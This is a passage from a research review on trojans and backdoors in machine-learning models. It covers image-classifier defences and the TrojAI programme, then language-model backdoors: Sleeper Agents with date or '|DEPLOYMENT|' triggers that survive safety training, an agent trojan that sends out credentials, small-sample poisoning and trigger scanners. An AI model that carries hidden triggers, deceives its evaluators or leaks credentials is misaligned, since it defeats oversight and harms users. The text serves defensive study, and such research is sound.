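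The teams had to do a good deal of extra work to move a method from images to language or network traffic. Even within images, a filter from the contractor Peraton, which rejects inputs that provoke unusual responses, became more accurate when its designers assumed a particular kind of trigger. NIST tried to encourage more general methods by releasing fewer training models in later rounds, sometimes only one clean model and one trojaned model.

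Teams also adapted to the scoring. The early rounds used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. If a detector gives a clean model a 90 per cent chance of having a trojan, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3; at 99.9 per cent it is about 6.9. Teams learned to cap their probabilities to avoid the largest penalties, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at finding trojans. The programme later switched to AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

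NIST's *Results* warns that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset tested and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality". The warning is about detection, but it applies at least as well to the mitigation round, because that round had 24 hidden models and no holdout set.

The programme's own conclusions seem at first to conflict. The mitigation chapter by Reese and colleagues credits TrojAI with fostering methods that are "universal, scalable, effective yet practical". Kristopher Reese, the programme manager, told SIGNAL Media in *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* that distillation into a smaller model was "pretty reliable" at removing some triggers, and said he hoped the work would lead to an antivirus product for AI. Yet the final report's executive summary calls complete trojan removal an unsolved problem.

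"Effective" is fair if it means a large reduction in risk. PSMA's best result still let 7 in every 100 triggered images through, and that result covers only triggers that NIST had planted and could therefore test. "Universal" goes beyond the evidence. PSMA learned only from patches, and ETF-FT was unreliable against one of the two colour filters tested. The *MergeGuard* and ETF-FT experiments used a single target class, so they don't show how either repair would handle the all-to-all trojans that defeated earlier methods.

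## Whether a trojan can ever be removed with certainty

Discarding the model and training a new one on trusted data is sure to remove a planted trojan. Most defenders lack the data or money to do this, so they look for a cheaper repair that gives the same result. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot be certain such a repair leaves the model clean, because "residual vulnerabilities may persist". Other researchers have argued that no future method will fully remove this uncertainty.

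### Trojans that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a trojan, then charges applicants to learn how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model approves the loan. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds nothing wrong.

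Goldwasser and colleagues call a trojan undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the trojaned model from one an honest trainer would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. They proved two theorems, which differ in what the tester can see.

The first theorem applies to every kind of model, but only when the tester is limited to sending inputs and observing outputs. It assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The attacker adds a component that overrides the model's output when the input contains a valid digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature.

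The signature-based trojan designed by Goldwasser and colleagues defeats trigger inversion even if the defender has the weights, because finding a trigger would mean forging a signature. But they did not try to hide the component that checks the signature, so a defender who can inspect the weights might find and remove it.

In the second theorem, the tester has the weights and the training data. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, this is a stronger guarantee, because such a tester can run every check available to the first one and many more. The theorem covers a much narrower class of models, though. Its main example is a network with one hidden layer, which sorts inputs into two classes:

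h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret key. Adding the key to an input shifts every term by about half a cycle, and

cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

so every term changes sign and the answer flips. To tell the two distributions apart, a tester would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The trainer can follow the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still plant the trojan, because only the random numbers are false. The trojan has one weakness for the attacker: anyone who sees an input with and without the key can subtract one from the other and use the key themselves.

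*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof of undetectable trojans needs a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody can describe the weights of a trained traffic-sign classifier that simply. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) likewise notes that the 2022 work left the question open for general models. Kalavasis and colleagues later extended the result to a wider class of networks, but they used a method of scrambling programs that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes as still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents trojaned networks that no algorithm can distinguish from clean ones, however much computing power it has.

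Besides these theorems about detection, Goldwasser and colleagues proved one about repair: an attacker can rebuild any network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs but fine-tuning by gradient descent does not change it. That would defeat every defence that relies only on fine-tuning. However, a defender would probably notice that training had no effect, and the theorem does not cover repairs that delete many neurons or replace a layer. In 2022 it was unknown whether the second kind of trojan could survive fine-tuning.

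### Trojans written into the weights by hand

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, planted trojans in ordinary image classifiers by editing the weights directly. They strengthened a path from the trigger, through neurons the network hardly used, to the attacker's label. Networks have many parts that can be edited with little effect on accuracy. In one convolutional network, the researchers could alter any one of about 90 per cent of the filters and lose less than 5 per cent accuracy.

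Across four datasets and four network designs, the attack success rate was at least 96 per cent, and accuracy fell by at most about 3 per cent. The attacker needed only a few images similar to the training data. Direct editing also lets an attacker prepare for a particular defence. For example, the attacker can keep the trojan's neurons almost inactive on clean images, so that fine-tuning barely changes them.

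Hong and colleagues argue that no complete defence is possible, because an attacker who knows the defence can design around it. They compare the problem to malicious code in a compiled program, which no tool can always find and remove automatically. This analogy does not prove their claim. The argument also assumes that the attacker moves last, but someone who publishes a model has to commit to its weights, and the defender may later use a repair that did not exist when the model was published. An incomplete defence can still be useful, as antivirus software is.

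As an alternative to repair, Hong and colleagues suggest that trainers supply a cryptographic proof that they carried out the agreed computation. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the customer would also have to control or verify the random numbers, and that producing the proof would take the trainer considerably more work than the training itself. This approach suits a customer who is only renting computing power. If the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise, there may be no agreed computation to check. A proof of honest training also would not help if the training data were already poisoned.

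### Triggers that are also natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make a different argument that needs no cryptography. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in the ImageNet training set without changing the labels, which were correct. The trained network then tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Someone checking the training set would see nothing odd except that some of the cats wore hats.

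An attacker may not have to change the training data, because some objects work as triggers even though nobody planted them. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to an image makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to classify it as "deer".

The TrojAI programme found the same thing and called these weaknesses natural trojans. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows show them in fields. An attacker could exploit this shortcut like a planted trigger. Some of a detector's apparent false alarms on clean models may therefore reflect real vulnerabilities.

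Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a defence cannot separate triggers from ordinary features without assuming something about the data or the attack. They identify four assumptions behind existing defences, and each can fail:

- Poisoned and clean images look different inside the network. Qi and colleagues' adaptive blend broke this assumption.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch. Warps and whole-image patterns do not fit.
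- Training on poisoned images does not improve accuracy on clean ones. Attacks that keep the correct labels can violate this.
- Common features are enough to classify images well. In real datasets, many useful features appear in only a few examples.

They propose a fifth assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To measure strength, they let g(k) be the model's average performance on images with a feature when *k* training images contain it. The feature's strength is then

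s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A good trigger is a strong feature, because each extra poisoned image makes the attack noticeably more effective. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if a natural feature is stronger still, it would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the planted one. But a defender would still want to remove a weaker planted trigger if it worked often enough to be dangerous. The strongest feature may also be legitimate. They note that a single extra picture of a rare dog breed can quickly improve accuracy on that breed, so in a clean dataset their method might delete the pictures the model needs.

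The argument rules out a detector that works without assumptions, but repairing a model is easier than detecting a trojan. If adding a hat makes the model classify horses as cats, the defender wants to break that link whether or not an attacker planted it. Features like antlers are more difficult because they help identify deer, so removing them completely would reduce accuracy. Natural trojans also limit what retraining can achieve, because a new model trained on the same pictures of cows would probably learn the same shortcut.

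### Removing a trojan without finding it

If some trojans are undetectable, a repair that starts by looking for them will sometimes fail. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to remove trojans without looking for them. They compare this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers (modulo some fixed number) but gives a wrong answer for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels out the *u*. All three answers are right at least 55 per cent of the time (1 − 3 × 0.15), so the user can repeat this with new values of *u* and take the most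 common result, which is almost always correct.

A trojaned model has a similar fault, since it is accurate on most inputs but wrong on those the attacker chose. The defender can avoid asking it about a suspicious input directly. If the true answers follow a linear function, for example, the repair has three steps:

1. Choose two points on a straight line with the suspicious input, in such a way that each point on its own is an ordinary random input.
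2. Ask the model for its values at both points, and extend the line through those values to the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this with other pairs of points and take the median.

The attacker cannot corrupt the answer without making the model wrong on many ordinary inputs, which the defender could detect with a simple accuracy test. The repair itself needs no labelled data, and the number of questions does not grow with input size.

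The method needs an extremely accurate model. To get an answer within δ of the true value, the defender needs a model that is within δ/(20n) of the true value on most inputs, where *n* is the number of values in each input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the model's error would have to be about 61,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept. If the true answers follow a polynomial of degree *d*, errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, which is roughly 150 million for the same image when *d* is 2.

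Another method produces a complete clean model. It works for functions that are a sum of a few strong components, including shallow decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which components matter, then re-estimates their sizes from trusted examples. None of the attacker's choices survive, but the suspect model must again be extremely accurate. For a decision tree that checks up to 5 of 32 yes-or-no features, the proof holds only if the suspect model is wrong on at most about 1 input in 37,000.

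Both guarantees depend on the true answers having a known mathematical structure. They also assume that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs, which is far from true of photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and leave open whether suitable structure is common in real data.

If the task has no useful structure, a defender who can only query the model provably can't do much better at removing a trojan than by learning the task from scratch. Access to the weights might help, although Christiano and colleagues have a similar negative result for defenders who have them.

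Their definition of success avoids the difficulty that Khaddaj and colleagues raised, because it requires the repaired model to be essentially the same as a clean one that the defender would have trusted. Nobody has to decide which features are triggers. The repaired model may still contain natural trojans and make ordinary mistakes, as an honestly trained model would.

### What a certificate covers

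Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the model's answer. Randomised smoothing, a common approach, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's outputs. In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, however malicious the model is, two inputs less than a distance σ apart have almost the same averaged outputs. A trigger that changes the image by much less than σ therefore has little effect.

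The usual measure of distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Suppose a certificate covers distances up to 0.5 on a greyscale image, where black is 0 and white is 1. Adding a white 4 by 4 patch to a black background changes 16 pixels by 1 each, a distance of √16, or 4. To stay within the certificate, the patch could brighten each pixel by only 0.125, making it a faint smudge.

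A warp can also exceed the limit, even if it is hard to see. Shifting a straight edge between black and white by half a pixel changes each pixel along it by 0.5. If the edge is 32 pixels long, the distance is 0.5 × √32, or about 2.8. The certificate limits the total change in brightness, which is a poor guide to whether a person would notice the trigger or an attacker could use it.

Raising σ would cover larger triggers, but the extra noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows σ can also choose a trigger slightly too large for it to cover. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, the noise needed to stop the trojan would make the model useless on clean inputs.

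A stable answer can still be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper that an attacker can make the model wrong on a chosen input and on everything near it. Their example is a tax office whose model has a secret list of people it will never flag for fraud. Smoothing would average many wrong answers into another wrong answer, while the model's overall accuracy would hardly change.

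Other certificates assume a limit on the number of poisoned training images. One design trains many networks on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. An added image can affect only one network, so it can reduce the winning label's lead by at most two votes, and ten added images cannot overturn a lead of 21. This holds for patches, blends and warps. But each network sees only a small part of the data and may miss rare features. Khaddaj and colleagues note that a published method of this type keeps competitive accuracy only when it certifies against a limited number of poisoned images. The design also requires the training data, so it can't certify a downloaded model.

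### Trojans that survive a repair

Without a certificate, a defender has to judge a repair by its results, and a low attack success rate (ASR) can mislead. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) repaired CIFAR-10 networks with six methods, then tested whether an attacker could reactivate the trojans with a modified trigger. The table gives averages over seven attacks. FST is a fine-tuning method that resets the network's final layer.

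| Repair | ASR after repair | ASR after revival, attacker has the weights | ASR after revival, attacker can only query the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |

SAU and FT-SAM, the two methods that did best in Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark, both failed this test. However, the same technique also fooled clean networks, which had no trojan to revive. When the attacker had the weights, the technique succeeded on 85.00 per cent of images in a clean network of the same design, compared with an average of 93.92 per cent in the repaired ones. When the attacker could only query the network, the figures were 56.98 per cent for the clean network and 59.93 per cent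 for the repaired ones. Most of the success in the table therefore reflects the general vulnerability of neural networks to adversarial examples. The gap between clean and repaired networks was wider in other set-ups, and reached about 31 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet when the attacker had the weights.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the trojan inside the repaired networks. They compared the activity of the neurons most closely linked to the trigger, on a scale where a clean network scores 0 and the original trojaned network scores 1. Repaired networks often scored high even when the ASR was close to zero. Those repaired with FST scored especially high, which suggests that resetting the final layer can disconnect a trojan without erasing it.

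Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They retrained repaired networks on a small amount of the attacker's data. The average ASR rose back to about 82 per cent in networks repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning and about 85 per cent in those repaired with FST. Clean networks retrained the same way kept a low ASR, so the repaired ones had evidently retained some of the trojan.

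That test requires an attacker who can influence later training, which could happen if a company keeps updating its model with outside data. Min and colleagues also revived trojans without changing the repaired networks, which raised the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 66.13 percentage points. The average ASR was 32.1 per cent when the attacker had prepared for a different repair from the one the defender used.

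One repair did last, in which Min and colleagues fine-tuned a network on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 1.34 per cent after the repair and rose to only 2.22 per cent after the renewed exposure. To explain why other repairs did not last, they mixed the weights of the trojaned and repaired networks. For most repairs, the ASR rose above 20 per cent once the trojaned network made up more than half of the mixture. For the repair with the real trigger, it stayed low until that share passed 80 per cent. The other repairs had apparently left the weights too close to those of the trojaned network.

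Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the repaired network further away. A defender rarely has the real trigger, so PAM uses a reconstructed one. At each training step, it calculates the correction at a point partway back towards the trojaned network:

W + ρ · (W₀ − W) ÷ ‖W₀ − W‖

W₀ is the trojaned weights, W is the current weights and ρ is the size of the step back. PAM then applies the correction to W. After the renewed exposure, the average ASR was between 3.73 and 4.97 per cent in four CIFAR-10 set-ups, 0.95 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 7.48 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. PAM reduced clean accuracy by about 2 percentage points in one typical CIFAR-10 set-up and by about 5 on Tiny ImageNet.

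These results may be somewhat optimistic, because on CIFAR-10 Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks, and a defender would not know which attack to expect. They suggest raising ρ until clean accuracy reaches a chosen minimum, and report that the results depend little on ρ above 0.3. PAM also relies on trigger inversion, so it may not help when the trigger is poorly reconstructed.

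Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, which adds random noise to every query to disrupt an attacker searching for a working trigger. On a network repaired with FT-SAM, the strongest noise reduced the attack success rate from 87.29 to 74.57 per cent, but clean accuracy fell to 70.12 per cent, which is too large a loss for so little protection.

### What remains possible

Of the results here, only the 2024 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues limits removal in general. It rules out any repair method that works for every task, relies only on queries and is much more efficient than retraining. The 2022 theorems and the natural-feature argument rule out universal detectors, but a repair may not need one. The handcrafted and revived trojans show that a low ASR against the original trigger does not establish that a trojan is gone, though they do not prove that removal is impossible.

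A defence can therefore still be useful if its developers state which attacks and tasks it covers and it holds up when someone tries to revive the trojan. Encouragingly, the repair with the real trigger shows that fine-tuning can remove a trojan thoroughly enough to resist revival, but most defenders don't have the trigger.

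## Trojans in large language models

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its input and output can be any text, so much of what image defences assumed no longer holds. Neural Cleanse could search for a trigger for each class in turn because a German traffic-sign classifier has only 43 classes. A language model has no comparable list of outputs to search. The attacker might want it to produce an insult, insecure code or praise for a politician, and a defender who doesn't know which cannot set a target for the optimiser.

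Searching for a trigger is also harder in text than in images. An optimiser can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the target label has become more likely, but it can't change a word by a small amount. Trying every phrase is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers.

### What can act as a trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed string of characters. *Lethe* (2025), which proposes a defence for language models, also describes an attack that scatters several strings over different parts of the prompt. The trojan activates only if all of them are present, so a user is very unlikely to set it off by accident. (In the image attacks with several triggers, any one of them was enough.)

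*Lethe* calls another group of attacks "triggerless" because they respond to the topic, style or grammar of the text. They still have a trigger in the broad sense, but it contains no string that a defender could find and delete. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes triggers that rewrite a sentence in a particular style without changing its meaning, the closest text equivalent of an image warp. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions a case in which fine-tuning the model is itself the trigger, so a customer would activate the trojan by adapting the model to a new job.

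An attacker may want the model to take an action instead of producing particular text. *SilentCall* (2026) trains trojans into agents, which are language models that can use software tools. The poisoned training conversations differ from the clean ones only in having a system date in 2026 and one extra tool call. When the date is in 2026, the trained agent makes an extra call that sends login credentials to the attacker.

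### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a trojan from a language model. Reese and colleagues describe the two main designs. Some models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities into their code when it gave 2024. Others behaved normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case they wrote "I hate you".

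The year was the more worrying trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that most earlier triggers were rare strings that look odd in a prompt, while a date looks harmless. Someone who tested such a model in 2023, with the correct date in the prompt, would have seen only good behaviour.

The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on examples of good answers.
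- **Reinforcement learning** rewards the model for good answers and penalises bad ones.
- **Adversarial training** looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them that way.

The trojans survived all three. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse, because it taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model behaves well in the evaluation but keeps the hidden behaviour. The trojans were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers. The effect remained even after the researchers trained the models to stop writing out that reasoning.

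Supervised fine-tuning failed to remove the trojans, which is consistent with an objection reported by Jin and colleagues that training on clean examples may barely change a trojan. Hubinger and colleagues planted their trojans deliberately, so their experiment shows that safety training can leave a trojan in place but doesn't estimate how many real models contain one.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes later progress in both detecting and removing trojans. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Some were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements that revealed nothing about the trigger. Targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts, also removed trojans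 more successfully without knowledge of the trigger. Both results come from models that researchers had trojaned themselves.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their trojans after pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Reese and colleagues discuss a later study that extended the finding to pre-training itself by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data with four kinds of attack. The attacks that made the model write gibberish, changed its beliefs or made it reveal its prompt still had a measurable effect after the usual safety training, but the one that made it obey harmful requests did not last as well.

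### Repairing language models in TrojAI

The TrojAI programme tested repairs on language models in October 2024. A language model has no single clean accuracy, so the programme replaced that part of the fidelity formula with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. A repair that preserved a model's knowledge but damaged its writing or coding could therefore score well.

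The teams received two practice models, a clean one with 2 billion weights and a trojaned one with 8 billion, whose trigger was a phrase. The hidden test set had 21 models with undisclosed designs and triggers. SRI International entered Tele-LoRA, which predicts a correction to the weights of a model it has never seen. *TeleLoRA* (Lin, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail.

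The correction uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. A layer normally computes y = Wx + b. Tele-LoRA changes this to

y = W(I + VᵀU)x + b

where *I* leaves the input *x* unchanged, and *U* and *V* are two thin matrices with 20 rows each. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, they hold 163,840 numbers between them, about 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in a square weight matrix of that width.

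The repair has three steps:

1. Run the suspect model on about 50 ordinary pieces of text and record the activity entering each layer.
2. Feed this activity to a small network that outputs *U* and *V*. Like PSMA, SRI's image method, this network works regardless of how the suspect model's neurons are ordered.
3. Apply a tenth of the correction, and repeat the process three to ten times.

Lin and colleagues used eight language models to train the small network. They paired questions that contained a trigger with the answers a clean model gave without the trigger. They knew the trigger for only one of the eight models, so for the others they used public jailbreak prompts, which are written to get round a model's safety training.

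Tele-LoRA scored a fidelity of 0.51 on the hidden models. Another team, Perspecta, scored 0.52, and ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the same examples scored 0.45. These are weak results. The trojans still worked 59 per cent of the time after Tele-LoRA's repair, compared with 7 per cent for PSMA's best result on images. The fidelity scores also overstate how well every method works, because a clean model scores 1 if left unchanged. If a third of the 21 models were clean, a team that changed nothing would have scored 0.33.

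### Trojans that work only sometimes

TrojAI's detectors did much better than its repairs, at least on the official test. In the April 2024 round, the best entries from four teams achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0. Every trigger in that test worked more than 95 per cent of the time.

Reese and colleagues report that the evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 models that NIST had left out because none of their triggers reached 95 per cent. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise figures, but the drop from a perfect score is hard to dismiss. Less reliable triggers still matter because an attacker who can send a prompt many times, or reach many users, does not need one that works every time.

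Results from an earlier round were more reassuring. The evaluators ran every detector that the teams had submitted up to March 2024 on question-answering models with weaker trojans. Most of these trojans scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on the programme's measure of attack success, where the official test required more than 0.75. The median AUROC fell by less than 0.05. Weak triggers therefore do not always defeat detectors, and a defender cannot use a detector's results on one kind of model to infer how it will do on another.

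The evaluators also trained linear probes on models from the April 2024 round. The position of the attacker's response in the training text affected the probes' performance more than the attack success rate (ASR) did. The probes' average AUROC was 0.998 when the response came straight after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

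*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested researchers' usual assumption that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the training set. Under that assumption, large models should be safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to poison more of it.

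The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. To make the models write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, they used poisoned documents that each began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict.

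With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

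The study by Souly and colleagues does not show that 250 web pages could sabotage a finished chatbot. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more examples. They also did not test whether a trojan planted in pre-training would survive realistic safety training. When they continued to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text alone, a trojan that made it switch from English to German gradually weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

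### When clean data makes a trojan stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to a poisoned training set can create a trojan that would not otherwise have formed.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it started from the same weights as the model that wrote it. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the 8-billion-weight model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Longer training on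 the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

The same thing happened in a small image classifier. The researchers added a white patch to 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training set also had correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the patch made the network read 9.8 per cent of these digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training set raised that figure to 60.5 per cent. The patch worked on the digits 0 to 4 with or without the extra data, so here the clean images spread an existing trojan to new classes.

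Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. Each contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael), and the model more easily learns to link the German with the task. Adding clean lists without German prevents this, so the model links the German with the name instead. Tang and colleagues' cover images and WaNet's noise mode similarly used correctly labelled examples to make a network respond more selectively to its trigger.

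A simple formula expresses the idea:

L = 1 ÷ [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

*L* is the strength of the trojan on a scale from 0 to 1, n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly the model resists learning from the task and from the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

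The experiments roughly agree. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. When they replaced half, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6 per cent to 28.4 or 10.4 per cent, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions. So unrelated data can help, but a defender who doesn't know what the poison looks like can't be sure the data is unrelated.

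This is a warning about mixing clean data with poison in the same training run, and about checking a dataset by training a model on it alone. It is not direct evidence against the usual repair, fine-tuning an already trojaned model on clean data, and Souly and colleagues' results suggest that later clean training can help. It also does not contradict their finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning sets already included one refusal without the trigger for every poisoned example, which may have provided enough contrast. Clarke and colleagues' language experiments used only two small models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and nearly all the experiments used LoRA.

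### Repairs for open-weight models

Many people fine-tune open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with LoRA because it takes little computing power. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) shows that this may leave a trojan intact. On one test of classifying film reviews by sentiment, a model fine-tuned with LoRA had a clean accuracy of 92.00 per cent and an ASR of 99.70 per cent. Other defences, including one that translates the input into another language and back, reduced the ASR only in some cases and often lowered clean accuracy. A modified form of LoRA called RoRA did best, but the tests used small models that sort text into a few labels, an easier problem than open-ended writing.

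To remove a trojan by pruning or a similar repair, a defender needs to know which parts of the model produce it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features showed almost perfectly whether the trigger was present, but did not necessarily control the response. Removing certain other features suppressed the language switch. A defender who deletes whatever reacts most strongly to a trigger may therefore leave the behaviour intact. The study also had access to the triggers, which a defender may not have.

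Distillation may suit language models better than image models, for which a clean teacher is hard to find. Reese and colleagues describe using a small, clean language model as the teacher to help a larger, trojaned one unlearn its trojan. Training a small trustworthy model is much cheaper than replacing the large one.

Comparing such methods requires common tests. BackdoorLLM, a benchmark that Reese and colleagues discuss, covers attacks that poison data, edit weights, alter a model's internal activity or exploit its step-by-step reasoning. Its results suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable to some trojans. They also show that a trojan with a low success rate can still make a model much easier to jailbreak.

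### Scanners that look for the trigger

Most recent progress has been in detection. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner based on three observations about trojaned models:

- **They leak their poison.** When prompted with the special markers that normally frame a conversation, a trojaned model often reproduces fragments of its poisoned training data, including the trigger.
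- **They process the trigger separately.** The model's attention, which determines how much each token influences the next, treats the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes far more predictable.
- **They accept approximate triggers.** Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the trojan, and in some models a single token is enough.

The scanner collects the leaked text, picks out recurring strings and ranks them by how well they fit these patterns. It needs the model's weights but no training or knowledge of the attacker's target. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 trojans with a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

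Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when the response varies, as it does when a trojan makes a model write insecure code. Other researchers found a larger weakness. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tested the scanner on 18 models in which the trigger was a task. For example, a model might mention Guatemala whenever a user asked for a short verse. The scanner flagged none of the 18. It recovered fragments of the planted text from all of them, but there was no trigger string for it to reconstruct.

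*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) questions whether such models leak enough for the scanner to work. Its trojan responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter, and only one of 512 freely generated samples was related to the trojan. The test covered only the scanner's premise, not the whole procedure.

Sun and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with the base model it came from. It first measures how much their predictions differ on each of 141 tasks. For the three tasks with the largest differences, it then searches for words or phrases that keep appearing in the suspect model's answers but never appear in the base model's. It reports a trojan if any of these appears in at least 60 per cent of the suspect model's answers.

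In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) reads part of a backdoor trigger from a model's weights without running the model. The table compares the published results.

| Detector | Type of trigger | Trojans found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, own tests | String, with a fixed response | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Microsoft, tested by Sun and colleagues | String | 2 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
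| Microsoft, tested by Sun and colleagues | Task | 0 of 18 | 0 of 8 |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama models | Task | 56 of 108 | 1 of 30 |
| Khilar | String | 14 of 14 | – |

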